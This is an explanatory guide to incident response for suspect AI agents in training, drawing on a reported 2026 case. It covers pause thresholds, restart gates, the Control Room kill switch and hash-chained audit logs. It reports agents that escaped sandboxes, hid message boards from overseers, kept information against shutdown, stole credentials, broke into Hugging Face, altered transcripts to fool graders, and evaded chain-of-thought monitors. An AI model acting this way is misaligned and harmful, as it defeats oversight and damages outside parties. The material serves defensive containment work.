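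The cost of a pause is the easiest input to change. If the harness saves the run's state and someone reviews it within half an hour, a pause might cost $500 instead of $50,000, and the threshold drops to 0.005%. There is then little reason to investigate before pausing. For this reason, the severity table calls for an immediate pause on urgent and critical alerts, and responders use the 30 minutes to find out whether it was necessary. Teams should calculate the threshold for each kind of alert in advance, since a responder who has to estimate H during an incident will be guessing under pressure from people who want the run to finish.

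### Fixed rules and judgement

A fixed rule applies the same way at night as during the day, and it protects a junior responder who stops an expensive run. Human judgement is weakest when most alerts are false. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

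But rules cover only the cases their writers thought of. OpenAI concluded from its incident that agents can behave in novel ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. People can also follow a rule's wording against its purpose, much as the Sol agent used a ban on posting messages as a reason to silence safety alerts. A responder who wants to avoid a page can downgrade a critical alert to urgent without breaking any rule about what happens after an alert is classified.

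David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, argues that the problem lies deeper than specific rules, in the companies' culture. The blogger thezvi agrees in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, and adds that no reasonable rules can withstand people determined to game them. This is a fair warning against relying on a severity table alone. But a written table is still useful to a team with a poor culture, because it at least lets a later reviewer see when the team departed from it.

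Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, propose fixed rules for plainly restricted acts and a language model's assessment for ambiguous ones. They illustrate this with a customer-service email agent but do not test it. For a suspected model, anyone, including an AI reviewer, should be able to raise a case's severity on judgement alone, but lowering it should require a person from outside the project and a written reason. Uncertainty then leads to more caution, and the responder can still act on something that no rule describes.

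### If the chain of thought becomes harder to read

The reasoning of the models in the Hugging Face incident was unusually helpful to investigators. OpenAI describes the models as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive graders, and it estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Criteria that depend on models being this explicit may stop working. In November, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects this kind of monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular escape attempts. OpenAI's finding covers only some tests, so it supports concern about the trend more than it supports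 his forecast.

Training can make the problem worse. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, training favours models that avoid flags, some by behaving better and others by writing less revealing reasoning. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of its runs, and it added technical measures to make this less likely. It also modified the design of a monitor for its training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. A containment team that studies a model during training should keep monitor alerts out of the reward and check what the model learns when a monitor ends a run early.

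Activation probes offer a sign that doesn't depend on readable text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models' internal activity shows a clear signal when they cheat to earn reward, and that probes can detect it in real time. Cheating on a task differs from leaving a sandbox, however, and OpenAI is still assessing whether its own probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. In its frontier training runs, OpenAI uses the reviewing model directly, without running probes first.

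Records of connections, credentials, shared services and alerts can reveal five of the six signs without the model's reasoning. Each severity level should therefore include at least one criterion that works without the chain of thought. A team can measure how much its monitor depends on the reasoning by running it on stored cases with and without the reasoning and comparing how many it catches.

In the earlier example, if the monitor's catch rate fell from 90% to 60%, it would raise 506 alerts instead of 509, and nobody looking at the queue would notice that the team was now missing four breaches out of ten. Only known cases can show the drop, so the team should replay recorded incidents through the monitor whenever the model changes, and add new incidents as they are discovered.

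## Pausing a run and allowing a restart

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the work continued or soon resumed. OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of those weeks, which shows roughly what people knew when they made each decision and gives some basis for estimating what OpenAI would have lost by pausing.

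### Three decisions before the intrusion

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the training environments had no internet access and no approved way for agents to communicate. On May 12, an agent left a note on the shared package server asking other agents for a missing file. By May 26, agents were also using the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the message board on the server and the forbidden connections. OpenAI has not said what the team did next.

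Training continued, and the model that later led the attack was partly trained while the message board and the outside connection were available. OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of the training runs behind this model. A pause in May might therefore have changed the model's behaviour as well as closing the gap.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes agents' posts on a public wiki about getting past sandbox restrictions and preserving information in case individual agents were shut down. On June 19, one agent noted that the wiki's pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, because the wiki's administrator, who was outside the company, was deleting them. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident. A developer should publish an address for complaints from people like this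 administrator and send them to the responders who receive its monitors' alerts.

On June 26, agents in an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit software flaws, gained administrator rights over the package server. The next day, a security tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. OpenAI has not published their reasons, but scanning and break-ins may have looked normal in a test of hacking ability. The intrusion into Hugging Face began 14 days later.

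Heavy use by the agents brought the package server down late on July 4. On July 5, responders found an unauthorised administrator account and opened a security incident. They took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought up a rebuilt server within about five and a half hours of opening the incident. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. The team in May and the responders in June had already seen the message board, but the leaders of the July response did not know it existed. If the incident system had shown them every earlier alert about the same server, those alerts would at least have included the June finding.

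The table applies the severity levels described earlier to each date.

| Date | What staff could see | Severity | What a pause would have held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A message board and forbidden internet connections | Critical | Training of internal research models |
| June 27 | A network scan, then the message board and the stepping stone | Review for the scan, urgent for the board | One evaluation |
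| July 5 | An unauthorised administrator on a shared server | Critical | Little beyond what the outage had already stopped |
| July 11 to 13 | No alert, although agents were inside Hugging Face | Critical, if anyone had seen it | One evaluation |
| July 19 | Unusual activity by accounts tied to the package server | Urgent, rising to critical | One evaluation |

The June case would also have been rated critical if the responders had checked the server's list of administrators. But the severity levels draw on these same incidents, so the fact that they fit here is no evidence that they would identify the next critical incident.

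OpenAI has not published how much any of these pauses would have set back its work, but a rough comparison is possible. Suppose that a pause on June 27 would have delayed one evaluation by two days, and that a day of that evaluation is worth a tenth of a day of frontier training. The pause would then have lost the equivalent of 0.2 days of frontier training. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On these figures, pausing in June was worthwhile if the chance of a later two-week pause like this one was above 0.2 / 14, or about 1.4%.

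OpenAI paused for two weeks partly because its forthcoming model Astra showed signs of critical cyber capability. If the incident accounts for only half of the pause, the threshold rises to about 2.9%. Including the harm to Hugging Face would lower it. Responders had just found supposedly isolated agents exchanging messages and reaching other machines. They could not have known how large the eventual cost would be, but they could hardly have put the chance of serious trouble below 3%.

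### From the restart to the first stops

By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents were back on the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package server. They set up a new message board the same day. On July 11, they extracted the first credentials from Hugging Face's machines, and over the next two days they spread through its systems. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board, 700 of which took part in the attack.

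OpenAI's timeline lists no alert during those days. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts tied to the package server. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37, 5 hours and 34 minutes later. In between, agents moved much deeper into OpenAI's systems. By 14:43, they were using stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including the security tool's own credentials. At 15:59, they took control of the machine hosting the package server, and at 16:48 they created a new administrator account. They also replaced parts of the evaluation environment with versions they controlled. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began stopping runs, agents solved one of their assigned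 challenges.

The timetable does not record when a person first opened the alert, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gap was spent waiting, investigating or deciding. Under the rules OpenAI adopted in August, an unresolved alert should lead to a pause within about an hour. A pause that soon after the alert on July 19 would have stopped the runs about an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

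Stopping the runs left the access they had gained in place, so the danger continued. Responders deleted the new administrator account at 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after the first stops. In the early hours of that day they also removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages.

OpenAI's claim that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach relies on hindsight because, according to OpenAI, staff used the investigation's findings to make the monitor better at catching these particular behaviours. Even if the claim is right, the page might have come only after the July 7 restart, well after a person had received the June alert. Earlier detection helps only if the person who receives the alert is willing and able to stop the run.

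### Who may pause, and how much

In June, the on-call staff considered whether they were required to stop the evaluation. A better question would have been who would take responsibility for letting it continue. Continuing after an urgent alert means accepting a risk, so it needs a named approver from outside the project, a written reason and an expiry time, like any other request at a gate.

The following division of authority is illustrative.

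| Decision | Who may make it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a run | The monitor, a responder, the requester or any colleague who sees something wrong | No permission; a one-line reason afterwards |
| Extend the pause to a task type, a model or a shared service | The responder on duty | Notice to the security lead and the service's owner |
| Continue after an urgent or critical alert | A security lead outside the project | A written reason and an expiry time |
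| Wipe or rebuild a compromised system | The security lead | The log keeper's confirmation that copies exist |
| Restart | An approver who neither owns the project nor built the fix | The restart conditions below |

Nobody should suffer for a pause that turns out to be unnecessary. If junior responders have to justify every false alarm to an annoyed project lead, they won't feel free to pause a run even when the rules allow it.

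A pause can cover one run, every run of a task type, every run of a model or every run that uses a shared service. In July, none of these would have been enough by itself. Pausing a single run would not have helped, because more than a thousand were sharing discoveries. Stopping ExploitGym left the same model available for other work. Pausing only that model would have missed agents from a different internal model. On July 19, those agents found keys that earlier agents had left on the package server and used them to regain administrator rights. When responders dealt only with the server on July 5, the model returned with the behavior it had learned in training.

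The responder should first pause the suspicious run and every run that shares a service, a credential or a model with it, then release runs as investigators clear them. A narrower pause disrupts less work, but to choose one safely the responder has to know how the agents are spreading, which is seldom clear in the first hour.

After the incident, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Responders can apply a rule like this before they understand the cause, because it depends on what a run can do. During the two-week training pause that followed, smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on customer products, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

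A wide pause also depends on knowing what is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving the model's family by July 23, but on July 29 it found and stopped another, little-used saved version. A containment team should keep a register of every saved copy of a model and every job that uses one, and check the register against the machines in use.

### Saving evidence before the repair

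Responders want to rebuild a compromised system quickly, but rebuilding can destroy the record of what happened. On July 5, OpenAI saved the package server's storage before rebuilding the server. The new server came up without the message board, but the leaders of the response still did not understand how important the messages were. Before a restart, someone has to read at least enough of the saved evidence to explain what the runs were doing.

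On July 20, preserved evidence gave OpenAI one of the clearest links between its own case and Hugging Face's. Agents had been storing files in an account on an outside service, and responders preserved the contents before removing them from public view. The files included Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these during its own investigation, which suggested that the two companies were looking at the same intrusion.

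Pausing a run early protects evidence as well as systems, because evidence can disappear while responders are deciding what to do. On July 19, temporary machines and disks that the agents had created were deleted at 17:11, 26 minutes before the first stops.

In a workable sequence, staff first disconnect the affected machines from other systems but leave them switched on, because shutting them down erases their memory. They copy the memory and then the disks. They also save the run's state, its instructions, the exact model version and a list of the credentials that were valid at the time. Network records should come from equipment that the run cannot access, since models have tried to alter their own transcripts. The log keeper calculates a hash of each copy, stores one set of copies where responders cannot change it and gives them another set to work with. Nobody should wipe or rebuild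 the machines until these steps are complete.

If people outside are being harmed, containment comes first. A responder who can stop an attack by cancelling a credential should do so at once and note the time, even though some evidence may be lost.

The model is evidence too, and further training would change it. Its weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model again, so stopping the current runs is not enough. Besides isolating the affected weights, OpenAI removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. It also stopped training and using models derived from the affected one, because they might have inherited its behaviour. For a suspected model, two people should approve each release of the weights from storage, and each release should specify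 the experiment, the machines and the date by which staff will delete the working copy.

### The restart as a separate gate

Pressure to restart begins almost as soon as a run stops, and the people who know the system best often feel it most. The restart therefore needs its own approval gate, with five conditions: investigators understand what caused the problem, someone who did not build the fix has tested it, monitoring is working, the run will restart at a lower access level than before, and a named approver has agreed in writing.

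| Condition | Restart of July 7 | OpenAI's restarts from late July into August |
|---|---|---|
| Cause understood | Partly: staff knew how agents had taken over the server, but leaders did not know about the message board | Largely, after an investigation with outside advisers |
| Fix tested by someone else | No published sign of it | Partly: OpenAI attacked its own environments, and CrowdStrike, a security company, checked key findings |
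| Monitoring working | No: the chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these evaluations | Required for tool-using training and evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Lower access level first | Slightly: staff removed a shared credential and restricted some requests | Yes: a limited way to execute code, then a review of each workload |
| Written approval | None published | Review of each workload, but no published list of who signs |

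By July 7, OpenAI had repaired the fault it had found, but it had not established what the agents had been trying to do or whether they could do it another way. On July 6, before the restart, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed. This was a small warning, because a failed attempt shows that one route is closed but may also show that something is still trying to get out.

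An independent test before the restart would probably have exposed the weakness, since the agents reached the internet again within about 24 hours of the evaluations resuming. A separate team could have spent a day or two using the same model to attack the rebuilt server, with no outside connection behind it. Even if the team had found no route out, the leaders would have learned whether their monitors noticed the attempts.

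The later restarts were much more careful. OpenAI restored a limited way for models to execute code, then considered each workload separately. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which made sense because that work could help staff judge whether to resume the rest. On August 18, a significant number of workloads involving Astra were still paused, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested the safeguards on smaller ones. The company says the work caused great cost and delay to its frontier research.

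OpenAI also tested new safeguards before restoring access to its long-running model. In the replays, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. However, when the new monitor pauses a session, the user can decide it was a false alarm and continue. In a containment environment, someone other than the requester should make that decision.

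None of the five conditions requires complete certainty. If investigators cannot find the cause, the approver can still allow a run at Level 0, with no live services, to help them find it. That approval should expire after one run or one day, and the run should not regain its earlier access just because nothing went wrong. Access should rise one level at a time, with a new approval at each step.

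### The agent that got online in September

The more careful restarts did not prevent another escape. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training was assigned to find information about the author of a blog post, using an offline copy of the web. Its search tool returned irrelevant results. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent tried other search engines, which failed, and then looked for the answer in a stored copy of the benchmark it believed the task came from. It tried to contact a public chatbot and was blocked, then reached the chatbot through a gap in the filtering of name lookups.

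The agent sent test questions and eventually received an answer. It then sent 18 more questions, four of which asked how to get wider web access. The agent had changed its attempts after the earlier refusals, which would have been a review case under the severity table. A responder has two hours to act on a review case, which would have been too slow here.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. But the run continued for about two and a half hours until staff ended it by hand. OpenAI says it had expected the run to stop automatically, and that when it did not, people were confused about whether it should have. The August rule called for a pause after 30 minutes of doubt, and the run went on for roughly two hours beyond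 that.

The September delay had a different cause from the one in June. On June 27, people reviewed the evidence and decided not to stop the run. In September, they were relying on an automatic stop, and when it failed, they were unsure what to do. An automatic stop should therefore report whether it succeeded. If the system cannot confirm within a minute or two that the run has stopped, it should page a responder with an instruction to stop it by hand.

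OpenAI's safety case for the training, its written argument that the work was safe, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. OpenAI then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and run further attack tests. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour. A restart gate should include the option to refuse a restart permanently.

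In late September, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, with internet access barred. OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, a count that starts on September 20. Condon reports that the decision to halt development more widely came on September 25, which would make the pause six days long.

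Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries meant to separate them. Staff fixed the weaknesses and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or that the monitors would notice only after an agent was outside.

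The October restart met the five conditions better than the July one did. OpenAI knew the cause, lowered the access level, and tested the repairs with capable agents, though it controlled those tests itself. METR and Redwood Research separately reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. On November 16, more than six weeks after the restart, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they do not have the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had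 promised.

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* describes a new environment with an internal search index, copies of web pages and an approved message board. Agents can practise searching and working together there without touching outside systems. However, live browsing helps agents become more capable, and stored copies can only partly replace it. For a suspected model, the isolation is usually worth that limitation, and staff can also read the message board.

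### Automatic shutdown and human decision

In November, OpenAI introduced a shutdown system called Control Room. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job receives an identification number, which the software running the model must check with Control Room before producing more output. When someone or something orders a stop, Control Room blocks further output for that job within 35 seconds. Jobs in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

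OpenAI's research code changes often and many people write it, but all of it needs model output from a smaller number of central systems. Blocking output there stops a job without relying on the job's own code. It also leaves the job's machines running, which helps responders copy their memory. But anything the job has already started may carry on. During the July attack, agents installed a program on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new instructions every five seconds, and cutting off the model would not have removed it. Responders still have to close connections, cancel credentials and clean up.

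CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives. If the monitor in September had ordered the stop itself, the run would have ended about 13 minutes after the agent first got through. If the order had come only after the same confused discussion, Control Room would have saved very little time. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* also notes that the system does not prevent a model from attempting something risky.

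OpenAI lets software make at least part of the decision to pause a run. A monitor that watches the training of every frontier model can trigger a stop, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The main argument for automatic stops is speed, since agents can spread within hours, as they did at Hugging Face and again on July 19. Automatic stops also work at night and are not delayed by concern over the expense of an evaluation.

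Human judgement is still valuable where software lacks context. A monitor may flag a permitted attack in a cyber exercise as an escape, or miss misconduct it wasn't set up to detect. A person can also see that two minor alerts are related. This justifies letting people order additional stops and end false ones, but it does little to justify making a serious stop wait for a person.

The cost of false stops depends on how many runs each one pauses. In the earlier example, a monitor raises 509 alerts in 100,000 runs, and 500 of them are false. If each alert briefly paused one run at a cost of $500, the false stops would cost $250,000. If each alert instead stopped a service shared by 200 runs, each stop would cost $100,000, and the false ones would cost $50 million in total.

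If the potential harm is $10 million, stopping one run is worthwhile when the probability that an alert is genuine exceeds 0.005%, and stopping all 200 is worthwhile above 1%. About 1.8% of this monitor's alerts are genuine, which easily justifies stopping one run and narrowly justifies stopping all 200. After the second check, 25% of alerts are genuine, so stopping all 200 is clearly worthwhile. Software should therefore stop the individual run on any urgent alert, and automatically extend the stop to all 200 when a second source confirms the alert or when the sign is critical in itself, such as contact with an outside system. A responder can extend the stop sooner.

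These figures are invented. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published independent tests of Control Room, the number of jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms. A team should record all of these from the first day, because researchers who lose work to frequent false stops will look for ways to run models elsewhere. OpenAI continuously checks for models running outside Control Room, according to The Insider, and a containment team needs the same check.

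Control Room also refuses all requests if it fails or someone interferes with it. This rule already covers frontier research, and in November OpenAI was extending it to the rest. An hour's outage each month would stop research for about 0.14% of the time. If requests were allowed during the outage, nobody could stop any run for that hour, and an agent would have a reason to cause the outage. The credentials for the shutdown service must also stay out of the environment it controls, since the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security tool in July.

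US politicians are considering who outside the company should be able to order a shutdown. Stan reports that one bill in Congress would give the power to the secretary of homeland security, while another would leave it with the companies. California's governor has told state officials to advance a shutdown switch and to test it regularly. Critics object that large models run in data centres around the world, including some that the company doesn't control. This objection is weaker for a containment environment, where the team chooses the machines. But a developer can still lose track of copies of its model, as OpenAI's late discovery of another saved model on July 29 shows.

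Whoever has the authority to stop a run, the team should hold a drill every month, without warning and at different hours. In each drill, the team should stop a harmless run and measure the time from the alert to the run's last action. The drill should include one case in which the automatic stop fails, so that responders practise stopping the run themselves, and it should end with a restart request that the approver can refuse.

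## Keeping an audit log that a later reviewer can trust

The person who approves a restart or reviews the case a year later usually wasn't there when the run went wrong and has to rely on records. Some of those records come from software that the suspected model may have been able to influence, so a record's source matters as much as its contents.

### What each entry should hold

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) starts with claims organisations make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". To be checkable, such a claim has to name the policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, whose duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest, requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. It does not specify which records settle a given claim, so a team has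 to decide that before the first run.

A reviewer of a containment environment mainly needs to check that no run gained access without a named person's approval. This requires a record of the time, the run and its access level, the model and its checkpoint (the copy saved at a particular point in training), the exact action and its arguments, the result, any alert, and the human decision with its reason. The checkpoint matters because a model's behaviour can change during training, as OpenAI found when it traced the rise in serious unauthorised communication between its agents.

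Teams can easily leave an action's arguments out of the log. These are the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao points out that a draft internet standard for agents' identities lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not its arguments. With only those fields, a reviewer could see that an agent sent an approved kind of email but not whether it went to the approved person. Khan and colleagues would also log each decision to approve, modify or deny an action, and keep numbered versions of the rules. They have not tested the proposal, but recording a version number takes almost no effort.

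The two entries below continue the case of run 212 with invented details. The approver refuses a live download in the morning and approves a safer alternative in the afternoon.

| Field | Entry 4417: refusal | Entry 4431: approved access increase |
|---|---|---|
| Time (UTC) | 3 November 2026, 10:14:22 | 3 November 2026, 15:40:07 |
| Run and task | 212, summarise a sales file | 212, summarise a sales file |
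| Model and checkpoint version | Research model R, version 18400 | Research model R, version 18400 |
| Access level in force | 0 | 0 before the decision, 1 after it |
| Request number and requester | Q-93, J. Osei | Q-97, J. Osei |
| Exact action and arguments | Fetch package "tablereader", version 2.1, from the public index | Read package "tablereader", version 2.1, file hash 5b7c, from the fixed library |
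| Alert | Open: the run tried the network settings at 10:02 | Closed by the responder at 14:55 |
| Gateway rules in force | Version 31 | Version 31 |
| Human decision | Refused by M. Lindqvist | Approved by M. Lindqvist for one use, until 16:10 |
| Reason | Staff can supply a scanned copy; nobody has explained the alert | Staff have scanned the copy, which cannot fetch anything new; the responder traced the alert to an outdated setup file |
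| Result | Nothing executed; the run stayed paused | Permit issued; entry 4432 records the read at 15:41:30 |
| Hash of the previous entry | a1f0 | 77c2 |

Nobody should be able to edit an entry after the system writes it, so any later event concerning the same request gets a new entry with the same request number. In a case Zhao constructed for teaching, the agent's record of one email lacks a request number, and the company lost that hour's approval records while moving its storage. A reviewer can't tell whether a person approved the email, so reporting either a violation or compliance would be wrong.

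The log should also record expired requests, pauses, changes to the gateway's rules and uses of the emergency account. The logging software should write a short entry every minute, even if nothing happens, so that a reviewer can tell a quiet period from an outage.

### Why a transcript is not enough

A transcript contains what the run's own software captured. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the software itself wrote. An AI model made these judgements from the source code, and another company's model agreed on 15 of the 16. Human annotators did not check this particular finding.

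Transcripts can be incomplete even if nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends more than one in a reply, the harness rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of runs, 19 of the 28 SWE-agent transcripts were missing calls the model had made, for this or a similar reason, and each still looked complete.

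Most of OpenAI's transcripts of the July attack on Hugging Face were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The transcripts also lacked timestamps for individual actions.

Some also contained deliberate alterations. METR investigated with Redwood Research, and their finding needs to be read alongside a statement in OpenAI's report.

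| | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Agents altered about 7% of the transcripts in places, on a small scale | No attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see |
| Material | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from July 7 to 13 and linked to the attack | Past training and evaluation runs that OpenAI reviewed itself |
| What it leaves open | Subtler alterations, and anything after July 13 | Attempts that OpenAI did not observe |

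The 7% comes from an automated search that found 96 altered transcripts. The search missed some alterations the investigators knew about, so METR expects the true share to be somewhat higher. The alterations it found were obvious small tests. The investigators saw no agent succeed in editing or deleting its transcript afterwards. The agents' written reasoning was about fooling an automatic scorer, not people.

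The two statements appear to conflict, because METR believes a grader would have used the same kind of transcript its investigators read. Both could be true if OpenAI means that no agent changed a log after the system stored it. A transcript can accurately record what a tool returned even when that output misrepresents what the computer did. Neither organisation has published enough to confirm this reading.

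OpenAI's statement gives little reassurance about these runs. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover them, and METR reports that OpenAI was not using an AI grader to check how the agents had reached their answers. There may have been no grader or monitor reading the altered passages.

Reviewers cannot reliably detect an altered log by reading it carefully. Dai and colleagues made one change in each of 115 transcripts and asked readers whether anyone had altered them. One AI model identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority in groups of three, identified 37% of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals.

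### How a hash chain exposes a change

A log is tamper-evident if a later change leaves a detectable trace. The usual method links the entries with hashes, the short codes that the gateway also uses to tie an approval to an action. The hash of each entry covers both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash of entry number i. The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0).

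A toy hash function lets the reader follow the steps by hand. Suppose H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry's code number and keeps the last two digits. The chain starts at 0. A request has code 12, a refusal 45, an approval 46 and a pause 30. Someone later changes the refusal to an approval.

| Entry | Original code | Original hash | Code after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
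| 1. Request | 12 | 0 × 7 + 12 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. Decision | 45 (refusal) | 12 × 7 + 45 = 129, so 29 | 46 (approval) | 12 × 7 + 46 = 130, so 30 |
| 3. Pause | 30 | 29 × 7 + 30 = 233, so 33 | 30 | 30 × 7 + 30 = 240, so 40 |

If the intruder changes only the decision, the stored hash of 29 no longer matches the recalculated 30. An intruder with full control of the log can avoid this mismatch by replacing the stored hashes with 30 and 40. The chain is then consistent, so the false log passes the check.

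The defence is to give another party a log checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries. If that party received "3 entries, hash 33" before the change, the reviewer recalculates the third entry's hash, gets 40, and knows that someone has rewritten the log. The reviewer also uses the number of entries to find the right hash to compare after the log has grown, and to detect whether someone has removed the latest entries.

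Tampering is easy to hide with the toy function, because changing the third code from 30 to 23 as well would bring the last hash back to 33. With a real function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a replacement that produces the same hash.

A log checkpoint protects only the entries written before it. If the log keeper sends one a day, an intruder can rewrite up to a day's entries. Sending one every minute reduces that to a minute's entries and requires very little data. A digital signature can't replace the outside copy, because an intruder who steals the signing key can sign a rewritten log. In July, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package server used to sign administrators' credentials.

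### One entry among 70,000

A hash chain is inconvenient when an outside reviewer needs to verify a single entry, because the reviewer has to process every later entry to connect it to the latest hash. The agents in the July incident posted more than 70,000 messages and files. In a log of that size, with entries of two kilobytes each, checking an early entry could mean giving the reviewer 140 megabytes of mostly irrelevant and possibly confidential material.

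A hash tree avoids this. The software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains, called the root. With four entries, A, B, C and D, the root is the hash of the AB hash combined with the CD hash. To prove that C is in the log, the log keeper supplies C, the hash of D and the AB hash. The reviewer hashes C, combines the result with the hash of D and hashes the pair, then does the same with the AB hash. The reviewer compares the final hash with a copy of the root that another party has held since before the dispute.

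Each level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can cover. Sixteen levels cover 65,536 entries and seventeen cover 131,072, so with 70,000 entries the proof needs at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

Certificate Transparency, a public standard for logging the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, uses such trees. A log's operator can also prove that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order. In a containment environment, the party holding the log checkpoints could require this proof with each new root, without seeing any of the entries.

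### Events that the log never recorded

Neither a chain nor a tree can show that an event was recorded. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with a harness that wrote false transcripts and protected them with its own hash chain. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed the check in all 28 runs.

Zhao explains why better hashing would not reveal an action left out of the log. Suppose an agent sends two approved emails in March and records both. If it also sends a third without approval and doesn't record it, the log, its hashes and any outside copies are the same as if it had sent only two. A reviewer can't distinguish the two cases by any method of reading the log, so the log alone can't support the claim that a person approved every email.

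The remedy is a second record, made by a system that the model does not write to. Dai and colleagues recorded activity at two points that a harness cannot avoid, capturing everything that passed between the harness and the model at one, and the programs started and files changed at the other. Software then compared this record with the transcript. Anything found only in the second record had been omitted from the transcript, and anything found only in the transcript had been invented or altered.

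In their strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before carrying out 84 runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and reported no inventions in the 84 unaltered transcripts. It reported omissions in 15 of those transcripts, and these were the calls that SWE-agent had really dropped. Results were worse on an earlier set, where the rules chosen in advance flagged 37 of 115 unaltered transcripts. The researchers reduced this to one only by adding exceptions after seeing the data. A team adopting the method should expect to make similar adjustments for each new harness.

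The researchers also gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to write additions that would escape notice. In the first round, 35 of its 50 attempts succeeded. After a one-line repair, all 50 attempts in the second round failed.

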